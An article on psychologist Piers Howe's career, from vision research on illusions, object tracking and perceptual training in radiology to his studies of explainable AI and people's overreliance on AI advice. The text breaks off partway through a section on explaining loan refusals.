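# Piers Howe: from vision science to research on human trust in AI

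## Education, academic posts and collaborators

Piers Howe is a professor of psychology at the University of Melbourne. He trained as a vision scientist and spent the first part of his career studying illusions, attention and how people track moving objects. Most of his current work examines how misinformation spreads, especially on social media, and what might slow it down. Since 2017 he has also co-written studies relevant to trust in artificial intelligence (AI), which examine how people respond to explanations and advice from AI systems.

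On the University of Melbourne's *Information and Influence Lab* page, Howe's group gives misinformation as its primary focus, followed by explainable AI and the wisdom of crowds. The group studies explanations because AI helps misinformation spread and people increasingly use AI to counter it, which the group holds they cannot do ethically unless humans can understand the AI's decisions. Trust is not one of the three themes, and most of Howe's AI studies measured something related instead, such as reliance, preference or perceived quality.

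Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on an adviser or system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the adviser or system recommends. A visitor driving through a strange city may rely on a navigation app she doesn't trust because she has no map, while her host may trust the same app but never use it because he knows the roads.

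Automation bias is relying too much on an automated system, including following it when it is wrong. A driver shows it if she passes a "road closed" sign because her navigation app's route goes that way. Explainable AI refers to methods that give people understandable reasons for an AI system's decisions. Much of the interest in these methods comes from the hope that such reasons will help people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones.

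### Oxford, Boston and Harvard

Howe holds a master's degree from Oxford and a PhD from Boston University, according to the University of Melbourne's *Prof Piers Howe* profile, which gives no subjects or dates. Those come from two weaker sources. *Rate My Professor Piers Howe*, on the careers and student-ratings site AcademicJobs, lists a combined BA and MA in physics from 1998 and a doctorate in cognitive science from 2003. It is the only source for the physics degree. *Piers DL Howe*, on the user-edited academic family tree Neurotree, lists him as a graduate student of Stephen Grossberg from 1999 to 2003. The two sources agree on the year of the doctorate, which also fits his publication record, since his first paper appeared in 2001 and a joint paper with Grossberg in 2003.

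Grossberg's own PhD was in mathematics. According to Boston University's *Stephen Grossberg* page, he was founding chairman of the Department of Cognitive and Neural Systems and founding president of the International Neural Network Society. Howe's thesis, on how the cortex produces the perception of depth and lightness, combined neural models with experiments on human observers. The models were theories of how the brain sees, unlike the AI systems in his later studies. His 2003 paper with Grossberg presented a similar model of how the layers of the visual cortex might turn the slightly different images in the two eyes into a perception of solid surfaces.

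In 2004 Howe received a Helen Hay Whitney fellowship, which funds postdoctoral research training. He presumably held it under Margaret Livingstone, a neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School, since Neurotree dates his postdoctoral work with her from 2003. They published together on cells in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and on several illusions. He also wrote a 2009 paper on afterimages with David Hubel, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the visual system.

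In one of the Harvard studies, *The Use of the Cancellation Technique to Quantify the Hermann Grid Illusion*, Howe and Livingstone (2007) tested a common method for measuring the strength of the illusion. The Hermann grid is a set of mid-grey lines on a black background, and most people see dark smudges where the lines cross. Researchers would place a white disk on a crossing and dim it until it disappeared. To test whether the disk measured the smudges, Howe and Livingstone bent the lines into waves or knots. This abolished the smudges for all four of their observers, but the brightness at which the observers could detect the disk did not fall significantly.

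Four observers is a small number for a finding of no difference. But if the disk's detection threshold had measured the smudges, it should have dropped towards the level for a disk on plain grey, which observers could detect when it was only 4 to 9% brighter than the background. It stayed well above that level. Howe and Livingstone concluded that users of the technique had unknowingly been studying a separate effect, the blanking phenomenon. AI studies that use acceptance of a recommendation as a measure of trust raise the same doubt about whether a convenient measure captures what it is named after.

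Howe also worked at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston with Todd Horowitz and Jeremy Wolfe, both specialists in visual attention. An undated abstract for a talk by Howe, in *Static Illusions*, places him in the hospital's Visual Attention Lab. The talk was about the footsteps illusion, in which a yellow bar crosses black and white stripes at a constant speed but seems to stop completely from time to time. Howe argued that the accepted explanation, based on the changing contrast at the bar's front and back edges, was inadequate, and he proposed another that also covered two related illusions. He and Horowitz also studied multiple object tracking, a laboratory task in which a person follows several marked objects moving among identical unmarked ones.

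The order of these two posts is not entirely clear. AcademicJobs lists a single period, 2003 to 2010, for both, and Howe co-wrote a 2009 brain-imaging paper with Livingstone and Horowitz, so the two collaborations probably overlapped.

### Melbourne and the move beyond vision

Howe has been at the University of Melbourne since 2010. AcademicJobs lists him as a lecturer until 2012, a senior lecturer until 2016 and an associate professor from 2017. He seems to have become a full professor recently, since a podcast description from October 2025 still called him an associate professor, while his university profile, which includes work from 2026, lists him as "Professor".

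By about 2019, Howe was Director of Teaching and Learning for the Melbourne School of Psychological Sciences and chaired the committee that oversees its academic programs. His classes had ranged from 25 to 800 students, according to the University of Melbourne's *Reviewer* page. Before Melbourne, he had taught at Boston University, the University of Massachusetts in Boston and Harvard Medical School. He also published on teaching, including a 2018 evaluation of PeerWise, a web-based learning aid, in a second-year psychology subject.

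Howe's research group was for years called the *Vision, Cognition and Behaviour Lab*. Its University of Melbourne page lists six themes: the processes behind visual perception, visual expertise, object tracking, behaviour change, decision-making and student learning. AI is not one of them, although the page's publication list already includes the group's first papers on explainable AI. The work on visual expertise included studies of how people learn to read medical images. The group moved furthest from vision in its work on behaviour change and decision-making.

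Howe and Andrew Perfors, another Melbourne psychologist, supervised Campbell Pryor, a doctoral student from 2015 to 2019 who mainly studied social norms. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, whether or not anyone approves of it. In *Even Arbitrary Norms Influence Moral Decision-Making* (2019), Pryor, Perfors and Howe reported that such norms sway moral choices even when they are arbitrary. This is hard to explain if people conform only because they treat others' choices as evidence about the right thing to do, since an arbitrary norm provides no such evidence. A second paper that year examined conformity to the norms of people with opposing political or social beliefs. Howe also applied the idea outside the laboratory, in a 2018 study that used information about community norms to encourage residents to prepare for wildfires.

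Howe's work on crowds began with the problem of how to combine many people's judgments without knowing which of them are experts. He worked on this with the economist Tom Wilkening and with Marcellin Martinie, the doctoral student they supervised together from 2016 to 2020. Their approach uses meta-predictions, which are people's guesses about how others will answer. Suppose a researcher asks a crowd overseas whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Many will say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Canberra will say no but expect many others to say yes. The second group predicts the crowd's answers better, so a researcher who collects both answers and guesses can identify the likely experts without any record of their past performance.

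Wilkening, Martinie and Howe published versions of this method in 2020 and 2021. In 2024 they published a paper on using people's expertise in other subjects as a guide when nobody's expertise in the subject at hand is known. This work concerns when people should rely on human advisers, and the same question arises in the studies of AI systems.

It is unclear exactly when Howe began researching misinformation. His University of Melbourne profile includes a 2018 research contract on modelling information and influence in human populations. The Conversation's undated page *A/Prof Piers Howe* lists him as director of the vision lab but describes research on how to stop people from passing on false information, so he had taken up the subject before the group changed its name.

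### The AI collaborators and CAIDE

Howe, an experimental psychologist, came to AI through computer scientists at his own university. He wrote his first paper on the subject, a 2017 workshop paper on explainable AI, with Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg. Miller had the most direct expertise. The Centre for AI and Digital Ethics' *CAIDE Capacities and Expertise* page, which dates from his time as the centre's co-director, lists his field as human–AI interaction, explainable AI, accountability and trust, and mentions his use of theories from the social sciences. Sonenberg, a professor of computing and information systems, co-wrote nearly all of Howe's papers about explanation. Mor Vered, also a computer scientist, was first author of two experimental papers with the group, one in 2020 on giving people information about an AI system when they ask for it and one in 2023 on explanation and automation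 bias.

The record does not show that Howe did this work through the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics (CAIDE), an interdisciplinary centre at Melbourne that Miller helped to run. Howe, Miller and Sonenberg had already been publishing together for three years when CAIDE opened in March 2020. In June 2026 its *People* page listed Sonenberg on the advisory board but did not list Howe among the staff, theme leaders, collaborators or associates. The centre is open to psychologists, since one of its theme leaders, Caitlin Hitchcock, comes from Howe's school.

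Howe is also absent from the archived expertise page and from the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics' *CAIDE End of Year Report* (2021), which covers the centre's researchers, seed-funded projects, events and wider community in some detail. (The Piers in that report is Piers Gooding, of the law school.) Several of Howe's co-authors do appear in the report, including Miller, Henrietta Lyons (then a doctoral student) and Atif Ahmad (who later wrote with Howe on disinformation). Its publication list also has a 2021 paper on formalising human trust in AI, whose authors include Miller but not Howe. Howe's documented link to CAIDE is therefore through co-authors, and there is no sign that he had a post or project of his own there.

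Howe worked with three other collaborators in his later research on misinformation and chatbots. Nicolas Fay, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, has studied with him what makes messages persuade and spread, and whether false claims about a person keep their effect after a retraction. Morgan Saletta works on disinformation and influence operations, and co-wrote Howe's reports to government. Eduard Hovy has a background in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. All three worked with Howe on a 2023 study of how people judge ChatGPT's advice, the only paper on his publication list that Hovy co-wrote.

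### Present roles

Howe heads the Information and Influence Lab and co-chairs the Information and Influence Hub, a larger interdisciplinary network at the University of Melbourne. He also co-chairs one of the university's Hallmark research initiatives, named "Fighting Harmful Online Content" on the lab's page and "Fighting Harmful Online Communication" in the university's biography, *Associate Professor Piers Howe*. According to the biography, he has secured more than $5.5 million in competitive funding through the Hub and the Hallmark initiative. He is also an academic editor of the journal *PLOS One* and a member of the International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of experts that assesses the science on disinformation and influence operations and advises policymakers.

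His government work is almost all about disinformation. He and Saletta wrote two reports for Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, one in 2024 (63 pages) and one in 2025 (59 pages), to help it draw up a national plan for resilience to foreign disinformation. According to *Associate Professor Piers Howe*, a profile on the website of the research network AVERT, the Department of Defence has also commissioned work from him. According to his University of Melbourne biography, his research has shaped national policy. Outsiders cannot yet check this claim against the two reports, which the University of Melbourne lab describes as not ready for public release.

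## Visual attention, object tracking and reading medical images

In his early papers, Howe studied how people see depth, lightness and motion, often by working out why an illusion happens. In the footsteps illusion, for example, a bar moves steadily across a striped background, but the speed people perceive must depend on the background as well as the bar's movement. Howe, Livingstone and three colleagues published an explanation of this and three other illusions in 2006, according to the publication list of the Information and Influence Lab. Much of Howe's research over the next decade was about how people follow several moving things at once, which is a harder task for the viewer.

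### One focus of attention or several?

In a typical trial of multiple object tracking, a screen shows ten identical discs. Four of them, the targets, turn red for about a second, while the other six are distractors. The targets then return to their original colour, and all ten discs start to move unpredictably, often passing close to each other. After several seconds they stop, and the observer picks out the four targets. Because the discs look identical, an observer who loses track of a target can only guess which disc it is.

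The number of moving objects people can follow depends on the display. According to *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation* (Adamian, Akalan and Andersen, 2026), it can be eight or nine if the objects move slowly but only one if they move very fast. Researchers have long disagreed about how people follow several objects at once. On the parallel account, attention splits and stays on all the targets at once. On the serial account, a single focus of attention jumps from target to target and updates the remembered position of each before moving on.

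Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm, who introduced the task in 1988, tried to rule out the serial account by calculation. Using assumptions about the speed of attention that they thought favored that account, they estimated that an observer who switched between targets would score no more than about 40% on their display. Their observers scored 87%. But if attention can move faster than Pylyshyn and Storm assumed, a serial tracker might reach 87% too.

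In *Distinguishing between parallel and serial accounts of multiple object tracking*, Howe, Cohen and colleagues (2010) used a comparison that needs no such estimate. Each object moved for only part of the time. The objects all moved and paused together in the simultaneous condition, and took turns moving in the sequential condition.

Suppose there are four targets, A, B, C and D, and each spell of movement lasts one second. In the simultaneous condition all four move for a second and then rest for a second. In the sequential condition A and B move while C and D rest, and then they swap. Each target moves for the same total time either way. Now imagine a serial tracker that spends a tenth of a second on each target. When all four are moving, it gets back to A every four-tenths of a second. When only A and B are moving, it can skip C and D and get back to A every two-tenths. A has then moved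 half as far since the last visit, so the tracker is less likely to land on a distractor by mistake. A serial tracker should therefore do better in the sequential condition. A parallel tracker keeps some attention on A the whole time, whatever the other three are doing, so it should do equally well in both. (These timings are invented, but the logic is that of the 2010 experiments.)

Howe and his colleagues found that the observers did at least as well in the simultaneous condition as in the sequential one, for every number and arrangement of targets tested. They concluded that the results fit a parallel account more directly.

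The result counts against a simple serial tracker but doesn't rule out other kinds. A tracker that kept visiting all four targets, including the resting ones, would gain nothing from the pauses. The parallel account also predicts equal performance in the two conditions, so it doesn't explain why moving everything together sometimes helped. Memory might explain it, because in the sequential condition an observer has to remember where the resting targets are while following the others. That extra demand could hide a serial tracker's advantage. In 2017 Howe, with Mark Lapierre and Simon Cropper, reported that object tracking and visual working memory share some of their processing, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss.

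A later experiment with the same logic gave mixed results. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Studies of the Attention Processing Model in Multiple Object Tracking Task*, tested 33 students with balls that moved unpredictably in two dimensions, whereas the 2010 stimuli were lattices of four dots that moved clockwise or anticlockwise. With two targets, the students scored 98% when the balls took turns moving and 92% when they all moved together, as expected if people track targets one at a time. With six targets, they also did better when the balls took turns, by 62% to 57%. They did better when all the balls moved together only with four targets, by 65% to 33%.

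Liang and colleagues concluded from this that people change how they track as the number of targets changes. But the 33% score is strange, because the same students scored 62% with six targets in the same condition, and tracking normally gets harder with more targets. If the 33% is due to a quirk of the display or an error, the experiment mostly contradicts the 2010 finding.

### What limits tracking

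Howe and Alex Holcombe, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, later studied the limits of tracking. In *Motion information is sometimes used as an aid to the visual tracking*, Howe and Holcombe (2012) tested whether people use an object's direction of travel or only its position at each moment. They compared objects that moved in straight lines with objects that changed direction at random. In three experiments, observers tracked two targets better when the paths were straight, but the type of path made no difference with four targets.

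One interpretation is that people predict where targets are going, but for only one or two at a time. A simpler one is that straight paths make objects easier to tell apart. If a target is heading left and a nearby distractor is heading up, the observer can use their directions to distinguish them as they pass, without predicting where either will go. Several other studies found no sign that people extrapolate an object's path, but in 2015 Howe and his student Tina Luu reported that people do extrapolate when the experimenter controls their eye movements.

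Computer modelling has given some support for the use of motion. *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* (2024) describes a model that updates the attended locations one after another, in rotation. Using only the objects' current positions, the model had almost the same speed limits as people in one published experiment. In another experiment, where objects could cross paths, its speed limit was only half of people's, even with a single target. The modellers concluded that it needed more information than position.

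A larger dispute is about why people can follow so few objects. One theory is that the brain has a fixed number of slots for targets. Another is that objects interfere with each other when they come close. According to resource theories, all the targets share a limited supply of attention, so each extra target leaves less for the rest.

Holcombe and Chen (2011), in *Tracking a single fast-moving object exhausts attentional resources*, tested these theories with objects that stayed far apart, to prevent interference. People could follow one target at much higher speeds than they could follow two. The speed limit for two targets was about what one would expect if people could follow only one of them at high speed. Neither slots nor interference can easily explain this, since two targets should fit into the slots and the objects never came close to each other. In 2014 Holcombe, Chen and Howe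 reported finding no interference between objects over long distances, which they also counted as support for resource theories.

*Tracking Multiple Objects Is Limited Only by Object Spacing* argues the opposite. It reports two experiments in which large changes in speed and tracking time did not affect performance as long as object spacing stayed the same. On this view, fast objects are hard to follow only because they come close to other objects more often. This fits crowded displays well but does not easily explain the speed limits that Holcombe and Chen found for widely separated objects.

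A single focus of attention that switches between targets is also a limited resource, because it has less time for each target as their number grows. Evidence for a limited resource therefore does not show that tracking is parallel. *A critical systematic review of the Neurotracker perceptual-cognitive training tool* (2021), a review of research on a commercial product based on multiple object tracking, summarises later evidence that a serial and perhaps rhythmic process limits how many targets people can follow and at what speed. It also notes that recent models combine parallel and serial processing. The 2010 conclusion therefore still counts against a simple serial tracker, but few would now treat it as a complete explanation. In *Attending to Moving Objects*, Holcombe (2023) adds that the left and right halves of the visual field each have their own tracking limit, and he describes the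 understanding of tracking as far from complete.

In recent work, Adamian and colleagues measured attention more directly by making targets and distractors flicker at different rates, each of which produces its own signal in the brain's electrical activity. The stronger the targets' signal relative to the distractors', the more attention favours the targets. In one experiment, 17 people followed four targets, and their accuracy fell from 97% at the slowest speed to 82% at the fastest. In another, 41 people followed four targets while the total number of discs rose from eight to 16, and accuracy fell from 86% to 77%. The targets' advantage in the brain signal did not shrink in either experiment, although an earlier study from the same laboratory found that it shrinks when people follow more targets.

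Adamian and colleagues concluded that adding targets weakens attention to each one, whereas faster movement and extra distractors cause errors without weakening it. They analysed only trials in which people answered correctly, so the result applies only to successful tracking. It also doesn't show whether people track targets in parallel or serially, because each measurement covered about three and a half seconds, and a single focus of attention moving quickly among the targets could produce a similar average.

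### Training novices to find fractures

Alongside the tracking experiments, Howe began to study how people learn to read medical images. He worked on this with his doctoral student Weijia Chen and radiologists at the Royal Melbourne Hospital. Radiology trainees mostly learn by rules, but people make many visual distinctions that they cannot put into rules. Almost anyone can tell a man's face from a woman's, for example, but few could say exactly how. Perceptual training tries to build this kind of skill by showing people many images and giving them feedback on each answer. In an earlier study by another group, medical students' accuracy at classifying tissue samples rose by about 13% after a median of 15 minutes of training.

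Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, wanted to know how much training a complete novice would need to match a radiologist. They recruited 142 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no experience of reading X-rays. The X-rays came from emergency patients whose fractures surgeons had confirmed. The researchers cut each one into two images, one of the broken hip and one of the healthy hip, so that exactly half of the images contained a fracture. Participants pressed a key to say whether they saw one. If they were wrong, the image reappeared with arrows pointing to any fracture. Six groups had different training:

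| Experiment | Novices | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 200 different images |
| 2 | 25 | 62 harder images, four times each |
| 3 | 22 | 320 different images |
| 4 | 23 | 320 images, twice each |
| 5 | 24 | 640 different images |
| 6 | 25 | 640 images, once on each of two days |

Before training, novices in the first two experiments were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training, everyone took a test on new images without feedback. Five certified radiologists, averaging 8.5 years' experience, and five first- or second-year trainees also took a test for comparison.

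The average novice improved with more images but never reached the trainees' level, even after 1,280 presentations, although the best novices did. Chen and colleagues estimated that the top five in a group would match the trainees after 1,037 images and the radiologists after 1,121, or about 52 minutes of training. They argued that looking at the top five was fair because radiologists are also a selected group. They chose the five using the first half of the test and scored them on the second half, so that a lucky run could not both put someone in the group and raise the group's score.

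The evidence that novices can match radiologists after less than an hour of training is limited. No group trained on 1,121 images. The researchers estimated that number by drawing a straight line between the results for 640 and 1,280 presentations, and the people who saw 1,280 did so over two days. The 52 minutes match 1,121 images multiplied by the 2.77 seconds that novices took to read each one, so the figure seems to leave out feedback and breaks. The study also compared novices with only five radiologists, and the task was only to spot one kind of fracture. A radiologist must also notice problems that nobody asked about and decide what they mean. Chen and colleagues recommended the method as an addition to ordinary teaching, which remains necessary for understanding disease.

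The study also tested two predictions drawn from artificial neural networks, which the researchers used as a rough model of perceptual learning. The first was that people would learn faster from difficult examples, as such networks generally do. But the group that trained only on harder images did clearly worse than the group that trained on a random sample, despite seeing more images in total. Chen and colleagues suggested that a set of hard cases misrepresents what an ordinary X-ray looks like. The second prediction, that people would learn well from repeated examples, was correct. Seeing 320 images twice was as effective as seeing 640 different ones, which is useful because medical images are expensive to collect.

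Hip fractures may be an unusually easy case. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (2020) makes this criticism because novices scored above chance before training and the best of them reached about 90% after several hundred images, whereas other radiological tasks take years to learn. The novices' initial score is weak evidence, since 55.9% is barely better than guessing. The speed of learning is a better reason for doubt. Howe's group later studied an ultrasound task that they described as difficult. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of training people to do it, and in a companion conference paper they tested whether adding annotations and breaking the training into steps helps.

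Screening poses a further difficulty because most of the images are normal. Half of the hips in the 2017 study had a fracture, whereas someone who screens mammograms may go a long time without seeing a cancer and become more likely to miss one. In 2016 Chen and Howe examined one possible remedy, adding images known to contain a target. They found that this led to no more targets being detected than screening the images twice.

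### Students and neural networks on the same X-rays

In *Computer vs human*, which appeared in a journal issue in 2019, Adams, Chen and colleagues (2018) used the hip images to compare people directly with machines. They trained two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, on sets of 200, 320 and 640 images, keeping a fifth of each set to check progress, and tested the networks on another 160 images. They compared the networks' scores with those of the top-performing novices from the earlier experiments.

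| | Accuracy at the low end (200 images) | Accuracy at the high end (640 images) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.9% | 89.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| Top-performing novices | 87.6% | 90.5% |

GoogLeNet scored higher than the students, and AlexNet scored slightly lower. The gap between GoogLeNet and the students amounts to about six X-rays in a test of 160. This comparison is rough because students who trained on 640 images took a test of only 80.

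Adams and colleagues were more interested in what such contests prove than in who won. Researchers often tested a network on one narrow detection task and then claimed that machines could perform as well as specialist radiologists. If a good student can learn the same task in about an hour, success at it does not measure a radiologist's expertise, however accurate the machine becomes.

These scores are out of date, since AlexNet dates from 2012 and GoogLeNet from 2014, and 640 images is a tiny training set by later standards. *Machine learning outperforms clinical experts in classification of hip fractures*, by Murphy, Ehrhardt and colleagues, used 3,659 hip X-rays and reported better results than experienced clinicians. HealthITAnalytics' *AI to Detect Hip Fracture Outperforms Clinicians, But Use May Be Limited* says another system also beat clinicians, in a study in *The Lancet Digital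 Health*. Up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from their first X-ray and need more imaging, and only a third of those turn out to have a fracture, so a more accurate first reading could spare many people a delay. The benefit would also depend on how people respond to the machine's advice, which Howe later studied with a simulated radiology task.

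## Experiments on explaining AI decisions to people

Howe has studied whether explaining an AI system's advice helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and which explanations they find most useful.

### Who explanations are for

In Howe's first paper on AI, *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller, Howe and Sonenberg presented an argument without an experiment. They warned that AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves instead of for the people who would use them. They took the idea from Alan Cooper, whose book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* blames badly designed software on programmers who design for people like themselves. A list of the numbers that most affected a model's output might satisfy an engineer, but probably not a loan applicant. Miller and colleagues wanted researchers to use what philosophers and psychologists knew about explanation, and to test their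 explanations on people.

To see how often researchers did so, they checked the related papers listed on the website of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They judged 17 of these to be on the topic. Eleven cited no experimental research on how people explain things, four cited some, one built its method on such research, and they could not classify the remaining paper. Only four of the 17 evaluated their explanations with data on human behaviour.

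Seventeen papers from one reading list cannot establish much about a field, and Miller and colleagues offered the survey only as an illustration. The survey is somewhat stronger because other people had compiled the list. But the scoring was crude, and a paper they admired got zero for its use of social science because it reported new experiments on people instead of drawing on earlier ones.

*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that supports their argument. It involved 194 graduate students from a course in which most students had some experience of data science. They wrote explanations for nurses, patients and other users of an AI device that screens for diabetic eye disease. The researchers judged that about 88% of the explanations would make little sense to anyone without expertise in machine learning. One student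 printed only an array of numbers for the pixels in the top row of the image. A written policy requiring plain language made little difference, even when compliance counted towards the students' grades.

These were students, not AI researchers, and Nahar and colleagues judged the explanations on their own, without testing them on nurses or patients. Still, the students made the mistake that Miller, Howe and Sonenberg had described eight years earlier. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), Martens, Shmueli and colleagues also think the original criticism still holds, and that researchers' interests drive the field more than users' needs do.

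### What people expect from an explanation

Miller and colleagues also summarised research on how people explain things to each other. They thought its most important lesson was that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. Suppose Mr Jones opens a window and a colleague asks why. "He was hot" is a good answer if she expected him to leave it shut, but not if she expected him to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. She would then need to know why he chose the window, for example because the air conditioner is broken.

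This makes explaining easier in one way, because the explainer needs to know only what separates the two cases, not every cause of the event. But it is hard for an AI system to find out which alternative the person has in mind.

People also explain things to each other selectively, usually giving one or two causes and letting the listener fill in the rest. They prefer causes that are close to the event or unusual. Explanations are a form of conversation, in which listeners expect to hear only what is true, relevant and necessary.

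Miller and colleagues summarised evidence that how likely an explanation is to be true is not what matters most to people when they judge it. People also care about whether it is useful and relevant, and they tend to prefer simple explanations to more probable ones. Miller and colleagues suggested that simpler explanations might therefore establish trust better. But a simple explanation could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing, so explanations may not make AI safer.

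The 2017 paper gives no personal reason for Howe's move into AI. His laboratory now says that people need to understand the AI they use against misinformation, but that may not have been his original reason.

The group's experiments had military, academic and corporate funding. The University of Melbourne's *Explainable artificial intelligence* page lists three funders for a project led by Miller, with Howe as a collaborator: the Defence Science and Technology Group (the Australian government's defence research agency), Microsoft Research and the Australian Research Council. The council's 2019 grant, DP190103414, was called "Explanation in Artificial Intelligence: A Human-Centred Approach", according to Howe's university profile.

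### Do explanations stop people from following bad advice?

The first experimental paper, *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020), was supported by defence funding. It is about people who supervise teams of robots or other autonomous systems with help from an AI agent that proposes what to do. Operators often underuse such agents because they don't trust them. A common remedy is for the agent to reveal some of its reasoning. In demand-driven transparency, the operator gets this information when she asks for it, so the explanation works more like a conversation. An operator dealing with an urgent threat can skip whatever she doesn't need.

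Getting people to use an AI system more helps only when its advice is good. The group next studied the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people rely too much on the system. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni, Howe, Miller and Sonenberg, 2023) tested whether explanations reduce the errors this bias causes.

The researchers used two very different tasks. One was a new version of Coloured Trails, a game used to study decision-making. In the usual version, players cross a board of coloured squares by spending chips of the same colours, and can trade chips with each other. The other task was a simulated radiology task. The researchers designed several forms of explanation based on cognitive principles, and were interested in both local and global explanations. A local explanation gives the reasons for one recommendation, such as why the system classified an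 X-ray as showing a fracture. A global explanation describes how the system works in general.

The explanations did not reduce errors from relying too much on the system, and sometimes increased them. But they saved time and often made people's decisions more accurate, without changing how demanding people found the task. Vered and colleagues concluded that explanations were beneficial overall, although the benefits depended heavily on the context.

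It may seem odd that people could become more accurate without getting better at resisting bad advice. But people also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. Suppose an AI system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, a user accepts 60 of the good ones and eight of the bad ones. She makes 72 correct decisions, the 60 good recommendations she accepted and the 12 bad ones she rejected. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the good ones and ten of the bad ones, so she makes 86 correct decisions. Her accuracy has gone up even though she now follows more bad advice. (These numbers are invented, and the study may have had a different mechanism.)

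Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It would be a bad trade if the two extra mistakes were missed cancers and the mistakes she now avoids were unnecessary second scans.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies with a total of 731 people and found that explanations can reduce overreliance on AI (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

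On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. On large mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer of them. Routes that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort of checking. A person can solve the problem herself, check the AI's answer or just accept it. If checking takes about as much effort as solving the problem, an explanation gives her little reason to check. But a large maze takes a long time to solve, and she can quickly check whether a highlighted route hits a wall. On this account, people accept the AI's answer to save effort when checking isn't worth it, not because they are hopelessly biased towards machines.

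This could explain the 2023 result if the explanations there did not make errors much easier to find, but that is a guess made after the fact. Mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because a route through a wall proves that the answer is wrong. Few explanations of a medical diagnosis provide such decisive evidence.

Whether a study finds automation bias may also depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal will reoffend. Some of the automation bias found in experiments may therefore occur because participants have no reason to try hard.

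But AI can also mislead experts doing familiar work. AuntMinnie reported in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* that, in a 2026 study, the share of cancers radiologists detected fell from 71% to 39% when AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there.

In a 2024 experiment, 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Some saw a local explanation, a box around the area that had led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, which the researchers classed as a global explanation. When the advice was right, the physicians made the correct diagnosis 93% of the time with the box and 85% with the typical X-ray. When it was wrong, they were correct only about a quarter of the time with either explanation. The box also made them quicker to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Every physician saw some kind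 of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better or worse without one.

A 2026 mammography study, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, had a more encouraging result. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and then with AI advice plus heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly altered 30% of the recommendations. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice before making their own decision, they followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without heatmaps and 17.8% with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

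That is a large reduction, but six radiologists is a small sample, and the error rate was much higher than in a real clinic. All six also seem to have seen the heatmaps last. By then they had more experience with the AI, which could account for some of the improvement.

The results of another 2026 experiment look more like those of Howe's group. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest had advice from GPT-4, by then an old model. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

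Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the step-by-step reasoning helped doctors catch the AI's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with a list from GPT-4 of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When GPT-4's first choice and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 80% of the time with the list but only about 30% of the time with the reasoning. But they also followed such advice about 30% of the time when they saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation. So the reasoning made them more accurate without clearly making them better at rejecting bad advice, much as Vered and colleagues found. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, but the radiologists who saw the reasoning were still more accurate after the researchers adjusted for this.

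### Explaining a loan refusal

In the experiments so far, people chose whether to accept an AI system's advice. AI systems also make decisions about people, who may then care most about how to get a different decision. Algorithmic recourse means giving them the information they need to do that.

Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, used the example of Evan, who earns $30,000 a year and wants to borrow $12,500 over five years. A model rejects him because of his income. There are at least three ways to explain this to him:

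| Kind of explanation | What it would tell Evan |
|---|---|
| Prototype | Here is a typical borrower whom the model approves. |
| Counterfactual | The model would have approved you if your income had been above $42,000. |
| Directive | The model would have approved you if your income had been above $42,000. You could look for a promotion or a second job. |

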